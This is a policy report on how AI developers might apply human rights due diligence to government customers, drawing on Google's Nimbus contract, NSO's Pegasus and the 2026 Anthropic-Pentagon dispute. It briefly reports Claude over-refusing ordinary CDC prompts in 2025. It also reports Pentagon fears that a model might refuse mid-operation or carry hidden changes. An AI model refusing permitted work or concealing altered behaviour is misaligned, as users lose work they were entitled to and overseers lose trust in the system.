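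The terms of the tender made the advice very difficult to follow. According to the internal documents, Google would have "very limited visibility" into how its customers used the service. It could not restrict which services or information the government, including the defence ministry and the security agency Shin Bet, moved to the cloud. Customers could use the service for anything that didn't violate the laws that applied to them, and Israeli courts had exclusive jurisdiction. If Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the reading that favoured the customer would prevail. Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years, and Google would have little ability to leave.

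The contract also required Google to notify Israel as early as possible if a foreign government requested Israel's data, and then to reject, appeal and resist the request. These steps resemble the GNI's procedure for protecting users from an overreaching state, although the user protected here is itself a state.

Google's own staff recommended that the company get "additional assurances" against abuse before going ahead. Nobody outside Google seems to know whether it did. Google apparently didn't take BSR's advice, because The Intercept reported in 2022 that it had made its full set of cloud AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry.

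Google describes the contract differently. In a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it said that Nimbus was for Israeli ministries using its commercial cloud, and that these ministries agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It said the contract was not meant for "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence. A spokesperson also told reporters, according to the Deccan Herald, that Google followed a consistent process for reviewing such contracts.

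Google's statement and the leaked documents may both be accurate. A contract can be directed at ordinary office work and still permit much else, and the internal documents anticipated unclassified work for both the defence ministry and Shin Bet. The acceptable use policy is little reassurance. Google's staff considered Israel unlikely to break it, because they understood it to be mainly about things like computer viruses and sexual imagery. Israel's finance ministry has confirmed that the terms of use include confidential amendments, and one of its lawyers told reporters that the tender did not allow Google to cut the government off.

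The documents show what Google expected around the time it signed, but not what the military then did with the service. The military may have done nothing terrible, but Google accepted terms under which it would probably never find out. When shareholders asked in 2025 for an independent audit of how customers in conflict zones used Google's products, the board of Alphabet, its parent company, recommended voting against the proposal, citing existing oversight.

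The assessment noted that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, would personally approve the deal, knowing the risks. Google therefore had an expert review, a clear warning and a senior decision-maker, which is most of what a due diligence manual would list. It still signed a contract that prevented it from doing due diligence afterwards.

### NSO Group and its human rights policy

NSO's Pegasus spyware can take over a phone, read its messages and switch on its microphone. The company says it sells only to government agencies, and Israel's defence ministry must license its exports. In September 2019 NSO adopted a human rights policy that cited the UN Guiding Principles. The company promised to assess customers before a sale, write human rights terms into contracts, and investigate reports of misuse.

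By NSO's own figures, its controls were stricter than those of most technology companies. Its first *Transparency and Responsibility Report*, from June 2021, listed 60 customers in 40 countries and said it would not sell to 55 countries. NSO claimed to have turned down more than $300 million in sales because of its human rights reviews. It had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, at a cost of more than $100 million. In the year to April 2021, it rejected about 15 per cent of new opportunities to sell Pegasus on human rights grounds, a far larger share than Ericsson's reviewers advise against.

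A spyware company should refuse customers far more often than a maker of phone networks. NSO did not name any of the customers it had refused or disconnected, so outsiders could not check the figures.

In January 2022 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and the digital rights group Access Now reported finding NSO's Pegasus spyware on the phones of 35 journalists and members of civil society groups in El Salvador. The phones were infected between July 2020 and November 2021, after NSO had adopted its human rights policy. The researchers could not prove which customer was responsible, although the targets made the Salvadoran government an obvious suspect.

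NSO's process worked at least once, though late. In 2021 the High Court in London found it more likely than not that agents of Dubai's ruler had used Pegasus to hack the phones of his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers. NSO had warned one of those lawyers in August 2020, and it later told the court that it had ended the customer's contract. Few people hacked by a government can expect such a warning, and this one came after the customer had already hacked the phones of lawyers opposing its ruler in court.

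In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist for supplying spyware that foreign governments had used against officials, journalists and activists, among others. WhatsApp had already sued the company over an attack on about 1,400 devices in the spring of 2019. NSO argued throughout that its customers, not the company, operated its Pegasus spyware. In December 2024 a federal judge in California held NSO liable for hacking and breach of contract, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive part of the award to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

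The judgment undermines the idea that a supplier can build and maintain a tool but leave all the responsibility with the customer who chooses the targets. It doesn't prove that NSO's policy failed, because the attack on WhatsApp took place a few months before NSO adopted it.

NSO said it could not see its customers' operations as they happened, but could require a customer to hand over system logs once someone alleged misuse. This arrangement relies largely on victims noticing that they have been targeted. Pegasus is designed to go unnoticed, so most victims will never make the complaint that would start an investigation.

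### What would have made the reviews work

Google's experience shows that a review before signing needs the power to change the terms of a deal or stop the bid. Israel had written the terms of the tender, and a company that couldn't accept them had to leave the contract to a competitor. An AI developer in that position should probably sell to a security agency only if it has the right to learn in general terms what the agency uses the model for, and the right to suspend it.

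Microsoft could cut Unit 8200 off in 2025 partly because it had lost the Nimbus tender in 2021. According to Globes, it is the only one of the three big cloud companies without a special agreement with the Israeli government, so its ordinary terms of service still applied. The defence ministry's computing units have since responded by moving a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, according to one estimate that Globes cited. A supplier that keeps the right to refuse service may lose the customer to one that has given up that right, in which case the people under surveillance are no better off.

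Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, had a different worry about this power. Courts and other parts of government tend to defer to security agencies, especially in wartime, so a technology company may be the only effective check on a surveillance programme, though it is an odd body to trust with that job. Berger asked where a company should draw the line once it starts withdrawing services, since armies also use Word and Excel. He also warned that security agencies may stop relying on private companies that can cut them off without notice. He suggested that companies should publish clear policies in advance, and that American lawmakers might consider giving the government a voice in such decisions. The case for published policies is strong. Giving the American government a voice would be less reassuring to a Palestinian whose calls were on the server, or to anyone else under surveillance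 by a US ally.

According to +972 Magazine, Israel's justice ministry feared in 2022 that foreign courts might order cloud companies to restrict their services to Israel. A ministry opinion that year noted that France and Germany already required companies to look for human rights violations in their supply chains. Under Nimbus, Google and Amazon agreed to put data centres in Israel, which helps to keep the data away from foreign regulators. An AI developer should therefore expect a security agency to care a lot about where the model runs, and should be wary of conceding this merely because it sounds technical.

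The reviewer's independence also mattered, though who paid for the review mattered less than one might expect. BSR worked for Google and still gave it unwelcome advice. Covington worked for Microsoft and found evidence against one of its customers. The journalists had the advantage of starting with intelligence officers, and the Citizen Lab with victims' phones, while the company reviews seem to have started mostly with the supplier's files and staff. A developer could copy the outsiders more cheaply than it might think by paying an assessor to talk to defence lawyers, local reporters and former officials before talking to the sales team.

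### How close is a hosted AI model?

An AI model that runs on its developer's servers is a lot like Azure. Both are general-purpose services that many parts of a government can use, mostly for routine work, and that the supplier can turn off. The developer may be able to see more than Microsoft could. A company can store a recording without knowing what is in it, but a model has to process the text of every prompt, so the developer can run automatic checks for requests such as ranking protest organisers by influence.

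However, the developer may have promised not to keep or read a customer's prompts, much as Microsoft had promised not to open its customers' files. Reading the prompts might not reveal misuse anyway, because a request to translate a phone call looks the same whether a judge authorised a tap on one suspect or an agency recorded an entire city.

The amount a customer uses a product can reveal more than the content it processes. Covington needed only business records to find that something was wrong, and an AI developer has similar records. If a border police force bought a model to translate a few hundred asylum files a day and now sends it two million short transcripts every night, the developer can tell that it should ask why without reading any of them. But somebody has to be responsible for comparing usage with the stated purpose, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have had such a person in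 May 2025.

Cutting off a government's access to a model could achieve even less than cutting off Unit 8200's storage did. Unit 8200 had to move thousands of terabytes of data before it could continue its work elsewhere. A ministry that loses access to a model may only have to connect its software to a competitor's model, unless the first developer's model is much better at the task or the competitor objects to the same use.

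NSO's Pegasus spyware is a weaker comparison. It has essentially one use, so NSO only had to decide which governments it could trust with it, and could refuse a bad one without affecting public services such as hospitals. An AI developer can't refuse every ministry as NSO should have refused every secret police force. The comparison is closer when a developer adapts a model for an intelligence agency and maintains it, because the developer then knows roughly what the model is for and the agency depends on the developer's continued help.

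### A model on a classified network

A developer loses most of these advantages if it installs the model on a government's own classified network, because the prompts and usage records stay there. Microsoft acknowledged in May 2025 that it could not see how customers used even ordinary software on their own servers, and secrecy laws further limit what a developer can see.

The Nimbus documents show the weakness of having the developer send in engineers with security clearances. Google planned a team of Israeli employees with clearances, who would receive information from the government that they could not share with Google. Such a team can keep the system running but can't lawfully warn the company's leaders that an agency is misusing it. Its members may well sympathise with the agency, as some of Microsoft's staff in Tel Aviv evidently did.

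Outsiders would also struggle to find out how a government uses a model. An employee who gives classified records to a newspaper may go to prison. The Citizen Lab's method of checking phones for traces of Pegasus wouldn't work either, because a model that summarises someone's intercepted calls leaves no traces on that person's phone.

Most of the developer's remaining options have to be in place before delivery. It can train the model to refuse certain tasks, although it will have trouble learning whether the model still refuses them in use. It can license the model for a year at a time, so that the agency has to answer questions before it gets a newer version. It can also ask for an inspector with a clearance, from outside the agency, who can read the logs and tell the developer, without revealing any operation, whether the agency has kept to the agreed uses. None of the three companies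 is known to have tried such an arrangement with a government customer, and a security agency has little reason to accept one unless the developer won't deliver the model without it.

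## Which state uses of frontier AI would the frameworks refuse?

Neither the UN Guiding Principles nor the Global Network Initiative (GNI) lists government uses that a company must refuse. Both rely on international human rights law, which a developer can itself apply to a proposed use. Of six uses that a government might want, the law supports refusing three: searching a whole population's messages, selecting targets without human approval, and secretly persuading citizens about politics. A developer could readily accept a fourth, translating public services. Whether it should help find software flaws or sort asylum claims depends on the conditions.

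### The three-part test

Most of the relevant rights are in the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty that binds its member states but not companies. It lets states restrict several of these rights under certain conditions. Under article 19, a restriction on freedom of expression must have a basis in law and be necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The three-part test of legal basis, legitimate aim, and necessity with proportionality comes from provisions like this one.

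The UN Human Rights Committee, the 18 experts who monitor the treaty, explains what each part requires in *General comment No. 34* (2011). The law must be public and precise enough for people to know how to behave, and it must not give officials unlimited discretion. The aim must be one that the treaty lists. The measure must be able to achieve that aim, be the least intrusive way of doing so, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. The state must show all this by pointing to a specific threat.

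Under the Committee's necessity test, for example, a state may not ban commercial advertising in one language to protect the speakers of another if it could protect them without restricting anyone's speech. But the Committee accepted a decision to move a teacher who had published hostile material about a religious community to a job outside the classroom, because the move protected children of that faith in the school district.

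The treaty's article on privacy forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference and doesn't list acceptable aims. In a 2014 report on digital privacy, the United Nations human rights office concluded that interference with privacy must also be legal, necessary and proportionate, and that the state has to prove it has met these requirements. It also concluded that collecting people's communications data interferes with their privacy even if nobody ever looks at the data. An agency that promises only a machine will read the messages therefore still has to meet all three requirements.

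### Why "lawful" is not enough

A government's use of AI can be legal under its own national law and still fail the test. According to the United Nations report, surveillance that national law permits is still unlawful under the treaty if that law conflicts with the treaty. Surveillance under a valid law can also be arbitrary if it is unreasonable in the circumstances. Secret rules don't count as law for this purpose, and neither do secret court interpretations of a public law.

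Suppose an interior ministry shows a developer a statute that allows it to "monitor communications in the interests of public order". Although parliament passed the statute and anyone can read it, it probably fails the first part of the test because it doesn't specify whom the ministry may monitor, who approves the monitoring or when it must end. With a more specific statute, the ministry would still have to show that it needed to monitor the people it targeted and couldn't achieve its aim in a less intrusive way.

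A contract that permits "all lawful use", the wording the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic, therefore covers at most the first part of the test. IHRB warned that human rights protection can suffer if companies rely solely on governments' narrow readings of the law. A clause that allows only "necessary and proportionate" use would be closer to the human rights standard, but the customer would probably interpret that clause too. A developer would do better to use the test to decide which uses to exclude, then name them in the contract.

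Governments sometimes cite an emergency to justify suspending rights. The Covenant allows this for some rights, including privacy, but only when an officially proclaimed emergency threatens the life of the nation, and only as far as the situation strictly requires. The state must also immediately tell the treaty's other members, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why. A developer can look up whether a government has done this, and a ministry has a weak case if it cites an emergency that its government has neither proclaimed nor reported.

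### Rights that do not fit the test

The ban on torture is absolute. States can't suspend it even in an emergency, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the UN Committee against Torture reminded them that "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture. If a security service wants a model to plan an interrogation that involves torture, the developer doesn't need to ask how dangerous the prisoner is or how many lives the information might save.

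Similarly, the right to hold an opinion permits no exception or restriction, according to the UN Human Rights Committee. A state may, however, restrict what people say if the restriction passes the three-part test.

The right to life is more complicated because the Covenant forbids only "arbitrary" killing, and deciding what is arbitrary involves some weighing. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* explains that a killing can be arbitrary even if domestic law authorises it, for instance because it was unjust, unpredictable or unnecessary. Outside armed conflict, the state may kill someone intentionally only if this is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. Protecting public order or national security, which may justify limiting speech, is not enough.

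### What changes in armed conflict

In war, international humanitarian law applies alongside human rights law. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, lethal force that complies with humanitarian law is generally not arbitrary. A soldier may therefore attack a sleeping enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, which a police officer may never do to a suspect. But the army must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

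"Proportionality" has a different meaning in each body of law. In humanitarian law, it compares civilian harm with military advantage and gives no weight to the lives of enemy fighters. A developer has to know which standard governs a customer's use, and shouldn't accept the customer's label without checking it. For example, a minister's declaration of war on smugglers does not put the border police in an armed conflict.

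When companies supply a party to a conflict, the UN Development Programme's *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (2022), a guide written with the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, asks them to assess their effects on the conflict as well as on people. Suppose an army wants a model to plan food and fuel deliveries. In an ordinary assessment, the developer might find hardly anyone the model could harm. In a heightened one, it would also ask whether better logistics would help the army keep a city under siege for another six months. UNDP's *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (2025) turns the guide into training modules, so a developer doesn't have to invent the method.

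Working for an army can also expose a technology company's facilities to attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross notes that humanitarian law normally protects technology companies from attack as civilian objects. A facility can lose this protection if it contributes effectively to an army's military action and destroying it would give the enemy a definite military advantage. If a data centre runs an army's targeting software and also stores a hospital's patient records, the hospital is exposed to the risk of an attack on the data centre without having agreed to it.

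### Six uses

The three-part test applies to restrictions that a state imposes deliberately. Severity (how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo) also covers accidents, which matter even when the state restricts nobody's rights. The results below are judgements, and people who apply the same standards carefully could disagree, most likely about asylum.

| Use | Result | Fact most likely to change it |
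|---|---|---|
| Translating public services | Accept | Someone's legal rights depend on the translation |
| Finding software flaws in government systems | Accept with conditions | The agency wants to exploit the flaws |
| Sorting asylum claims | Accept with conditions | A low ranking makes rejection more likely |
| Searching a whole population's messages | Refuse | A judge limits the search to particular suspects |
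| Selecting targets without human approval | Refuse | Good evidence shows that the system complies with the law in that setting |
| Covert political persuasion of citizens | Refuse | The government speaks openly in its own name |

### Translation, software flaws and asylum claims

A city council that translates its letters about school places and rubbish collection into thirty languages restricts nobody's rights and helps residents who can't read the official language. Some errors could still hurt people, such as a wrong dose in a clinic's leaflet, so the council should have a human translator check the riskier texts. The need for this ordinary precaution shouldn't make a developer hesitate over the sale.

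Translation is riskier at an asylum office. The US Department of State's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) gives the translation of asylum documents as an example of a function that, when it fails, harms people whose rights depend on it. If the model translates the word for "arrested" as "stopped", an applicant may appear to have changed her story. She needs a way to have the translation checked against the original before anyone decides her case.

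A developer should also ask where the text goes after translation. The United Nations human rights office warned in 2014 that many countries allow agencies to collect data for one legitimate purpose and then use it for another. If the council quietly passed residents' letters to the immigration police, its translation service would become a form of surveillance.

Similarly, a tax office that uses an AI agent to find flaws in its own software protects everyone whose records it holds, but the same agent could also find a way into a journalist's phone. The developer should therefore confirm that the agency owns the systems or has permission to test them, confine the agent to those systems, and require the agency to report each flaw to someone who can fix it. An intelligence service that wants to keep the flaws secret and exploit them is buying something much closer to NSO's Pegasus spyware.

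"Sorting" asylum claims can mean grouping them by language or predicting which applicants are lying. Grouping is office work, but a prediction can contribute to a decision to deport someone who is then killed, a harm that can't be remedied. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, a state violates the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights if it returns a person to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing that their life is at real risk.

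Suppose an office receives claims from 8,000 people in real danger, and the model wrongly labels 2 per cent of those claims, or 160, as weak. If officers read every file with equal care, the label may delay these people's cases by a few weeks. If claims labelled weak get a twenty-minute interview and a standard rejection letter, some of the 160 people will probably be sent back to danger.

Officers make mistakes without AI, so a fair assessment would compare error rates with and without it. A model that catches cases tired officers miss could save lives. The developer should therefore accept sorting, but only if it doesn't score credibility or recommend rejection. It should insist that the office test the model separately for each language and nationality, tell applicants about the sorting, and let them challenge it. The ministry's own statistics would then show whether low-ranked claims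 fail more often than they did before.

Amnesty International would go further and ban AI risk-profiling systems. It considers them discriminatory and says they may produce misleading results that violate human rights law, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). This argument is strong against credibility scores but weak against grouping all the Tigrinya files together.

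### Searching everyone's messages

Suppose an agency wants a model to read the messages of 50 million people and flag likely terrorist plotters, of whom there are 500. The model flags 99 per cent of the plotters and only 1 per cent of everyone else, which would be remarkably good for this task. It therefore flags 495 plotters and about 500,000 other people, so roughly one in a thousand of the people flagged is a plotter.

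If an officer needs a day to check each flag, the agency needs nearly 2,300 officers for a year. A better model would help a lot, but even a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent would leave about 5,000 innocent people under suspicion, and about one flag in eleven would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the model could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000. The agency could also run a second check on everyone flagged, but this would help less if both checks made the same mistakes, such as flagging novelists who research bombs.

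The sum shows that a flag of this kind can't justify an arrest, and that a salesperson who calls the model "99 per cent accurate" has told the agency very little. Judging whether the search is proportionate takes more than this sum. Medical screening also produces many false alarms, and people accept it when the follow-up is mild and early treatment saves lives. If the agency quietly discarded the false flags and the 495 plotters were planning mass murder, many people would support the search.

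Better accuracy wouldn't make it acceptable either, because a perfect model would still have to read 50 million people's messages to find the 500. The United Nations report accepts that preventing terrorism may be a legitimate aim, but holds that finding some needles is not enough, because "the proper measure is the impact of the measures on the haystack". People who know that the state reads everything may stop writing to a doctor, a lawyer or an opposition party.

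Legal authorities are less united against mass surveillance than campaigners suggest. Human Rights Watch, in its work on autonomous weapons, states flatly that mass surveillance is neither necessary nor proportionate. The UN human rights office was more careful, writing that bulk programmes "may" be arbitrary even if they have a legitimate aim and a public legal basis. In Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have strong safeguards, although it found Britain's earlier system inadequate.

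A developer should still refuse. The search affects almost everyone in the country, and the agency could intrude far less by asking a judge for permission to search the messages of particular suspects. If it did, the developer could accept with conditions, such as a separate authorisation for each search and a log that the court can inspect. The developer should also ask where the messages came from, because the United Nations report cites credible information that some governments have routed surveillance work through countries with weaker privacy safeguards.

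Cheap AI makes this use more tempting than it was in 2014. Unit 8200 could store millions of Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's servers, but its officers could listen to only a tiny fraction of them, whereas a model could go through them all.

### Targets and covert persuasion

The UN Human Rights Committee takes the view that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement unless it is established that their use complies with the right to life and other international law. An army that lets a model choose whom to kill without human approval therefore has to show that the model can tell fighters from civilians and judge when the harm to civilians would be excessive. Because errors would kill people, a developer should refuse this use unless it has seen convincing evidence for the particular setting.

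Such evidence is easiest to imagine for a system that shoots down incoming rockets, because it aims at objects and has only seconds to react. A general-purpose language model would be an odd choice for that job.

Requiring human approval doesn't automatically make the use acceptable. An officer who approves 300 targets in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each, which is hardly enough to find out whether a family lives in the building. Approval is a meaningful check only if the officer has the time and information to reject targets, and sometimes rejects them.

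A developer that rules out only fully autonomous weapons would still allow most of the ways militaries use AI. *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026) observed that armies now use AI mainly before they use force, to plan attacks and choose targets, and afterwards, to evaluate the effects. IHRB argued that a system which helps to prioritise targets becomes part of the chain that leads to an attack. It cited reports that Anthropic's technology had been used in some form in the US-Israeli war with Iran, and called on the company to explain how it was used and with what safeguards.

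Helping an army identify targets, with real human approval, is probably the hardest case, and the developer should decide it separately. The developer could start by asking for the army's criteria for identifying targets, which the UN Human Rights Committee says states should generally disclose.

Suppose a government facing protests over pension reform wants a model to run 10,000 accounts that pose as ordinary citizens and persuade individual voters to support the reform. The Covenant protects the right to hold opinions without interference, and the UN Human Rights Committee adds that any effort to coerce people into or out of an opinion is prohibited. But persuasion is not coercion, and governments routinely try to persuade people, so these protections alone don't settle the case.

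This use is unacceptable because it deceives voters. A voter who receives a ministry's leaflet can allow for the ministry's interests, but she can't do so when the ministry pretends to be a retired nurse from the next town. In its 1996 comment on voting rights, the Committee wrote that voters should be able to form their opinions free of manipulative interference. Exactly what counts as manipulative is unsettled, but even under the ordinary three-part test the government would lose on necessity, because it could make the same arguments in its own name. A clearly labelled government chatbot that explains the reform would be acceptable if it gave accurate answers and didn't record who disagreed.

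### Policing and immigration first

A developer can't examine every government use this closely, so it needs to know where to start. *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (Yang, 2026), an account of a GNI discussion, reports one answer from Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). She argued that companies should assess AI agents by specific use and sector, because agents can do anything from booking a haircut to probing government systems in swarms. Policing and immigration enforcement stand out because the most autonomous uses in those sectors tend to target the people least able to resist.

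She was particularly worried about systems that predict whom to target, match faces or other biometric data, and manage the resulting cases with little human involvement. Each step might look tolerable when reviewed separately. But if each is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, about one case in seven contains a mistake, and the person who receives the deportation notice will struggle to find out which step was wrong.

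Agents also change after the developer has assessed them. They accumulate memory, gain access to new tools and delegate tasks to other agents. Yang cited research in which language models guessed Reddit users' location, income and sex with up to 85 per cent accuracy, even for anonymised profiles. An agent can combine such guesses with what it already remembers and gradually build a profile that nobody requested. Consent doesn't help much, since a person who agrees to one use of her data can't foresee what the agent will do with it a year later. ECNL concluded that due diligence has to continue throughout the system's life.

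This is sensible advice about where to look, although it rests more on judgement than on measurements of harm across sectors. The sector is also a crude guide to which sales to refuse. A police force may want a harmless translation of a burglary victim's statement, while a welfare office may want to cut off payments to anyone a model flags as suspicious. A developer could choose which sales to investigate by sector, then decide which to refuse by looking at the intended use. The Global Network Initiative seems to favour something similar in regulation, since its 2025 brief lists risk-tiered categories of use, with matching safeguards, among the government measures that can protect rights.

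Wisniak also said that frontier AI companies often overlook marginalised communities and people in the Global Majority, meaning roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and their diasporas. A developer has its priorities wrong if it knows American police controversies in detail but can't name the security service of a country where it sells through a reseller.

### Can a company apply a test written for courts?

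Courts and UN experts developed the three-part test to judge states. A court can hear both sides and order a ministry to produce documents, but a developer has only an account manager and perhaps a policy team, and it can't compel anyone to disclose information.

The lack of facts about how governments use AI is a serious problem. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* found that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to analyze vast quantities of public and private data, almost entirely in secret. Official disclosure may not provide the missing facts even for more ordinary agencies. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) found that the US Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had not met even the minimal standards that the Trump administration set for disclosing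 their use of AI.

Companies also lack the democratic authority to decide how a country fights terrorism. Even IHRB, which praised Anthropic's refusal, agreed that strategic decisions about war are best left to legitimate governments and elected representatives.

Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, accept that it makes sense to consider humanitarian law when designing military AI, but warn that states may rely too much on industry to make it "lawful by design". A general who believes the supplier has already checked the system may check it less carefully.

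The usual reply is that a developer decides only whether to take part itself. A court can stop a surveillance programme, but a developer that declines a sale leaves the state free to buy another model, build its own or do the work by hand, so the developer can reasonably act on less proof than a court. It can also put the burden of proof on the state, as the test does. If a ministry won't explain whose messages it wants to search and under which law, the developer can decline without concluding that the ministry is breaking the law.

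British parliamentarians have given this reply some support. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argued that responsibility for preventing harm should rest with those best able to prevent it, and that the law gives AI developers far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations using their systems. The Committee was thinking partly of users with less power and fewer resources than the developer. That description doesn't fit an army, but an army still depends on the developer to know how the model fails.

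The reply gets weaker as AI models improve. If only three companies can supply a capability and all three refuse, they have in effect made the decision for the state. Refusals can also hurt people. If a developer turns down a properly authorised search that would have found one of the 500 plotters, the victims of the attack have no say in the refusal and can't vote out the developer's managers.

A company also can't judge its own part if the customer lies about it. A ministry can describe a population-wide search as a translation project, and the developer may believe it. Missing facts matter least for extreme uses such as covert persuasion, which hardly any secret evidence could justify, and most for asylum claims and targeting with human approval, where the answer depends on how officers actually behave. If an agency won't provide those facts, the developer should normally decline, even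 though this means it will sometimes refuse a government that was telling the truth.

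## What happens when a developer refuses its own government?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. A court in California has since struck down most of the government's measures, but an appeals court in Washington has upheld one that keeps Claude out of military systems.

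Both refusals were reasonable under the human rights frameworks. But Anthropic seems to have based them mainly on tests of its model and on its own values, and its limit on surveillance protected only Americans.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Judge Rita Lin set out these mostly undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

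The military's terms were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect certain kinds of intelligence. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

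Amodei had a different reason for each refusal. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons without a human, given the harm a mistake could do. More reliable models could eventually resolve this objection. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", an objection that gets stronger as models improve. An agency that lawfully holds scattered records about everyone in a city, for example, could use a model to combine them overnight into a file on each resident.

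In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services should permit "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

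At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

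Government lawyers later read the orders far more narrowly. They told the California court that military contractors could keep using Claude on work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to a legal briefing, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

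### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide everything the law leaves open. In his view, Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

Michael gave more detailed reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law and a role in approving operations. He later said the complaint about approval came from a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because an officer with minutes to respond to an attack can't wait for a company's approval. However, Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any control over operations beyond the usage limits.

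The Pentagon also doubted that Claude would work when soldiers needed it. Anthropic trains its own principles into the model, and a model that refuses a task at the wrong moment could endanger the people relying on it. A milder version of this problem had occurred in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Michael feared the more serious possibility that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude during a battle if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its lines.

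According to the undisputed evidence, Anthropic could not do that. Once the military has installed a Claude model, the company can't access it, change it or switch it off, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden changes. The same is true of any other supplier's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors'. The appeals judges took this worry more seriously than Lin did. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

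Lin also saw a contradiction in the government's threats to treat the company as both essential to national security and a danger to it. A company can be both, as a country's only vaccine supplier would be if it were unreliable. But the government's later conduct is harder to explain. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it.

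The Pentagon had a good case for buying from someone else, but a poor one for interfering with the boot seller.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the challenges went to different courts.

| | California court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures it judged | Trump's ban across the government, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under section 3252 | The exclusion of Claude under section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security |
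| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, by two votes to one |

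In California, Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped safeguards. He did not tell Congress which milder measures he had considered. The Pentagon's own rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it while he was negotiating the contract.

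Lin found the best evidence of retaliation in the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason to consider it a greater risk. She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon may still stop using Claude whenever it likes under her ruling.

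When she temporarily blocked the same measures in March, Michael called her decision "a disgrace" with dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

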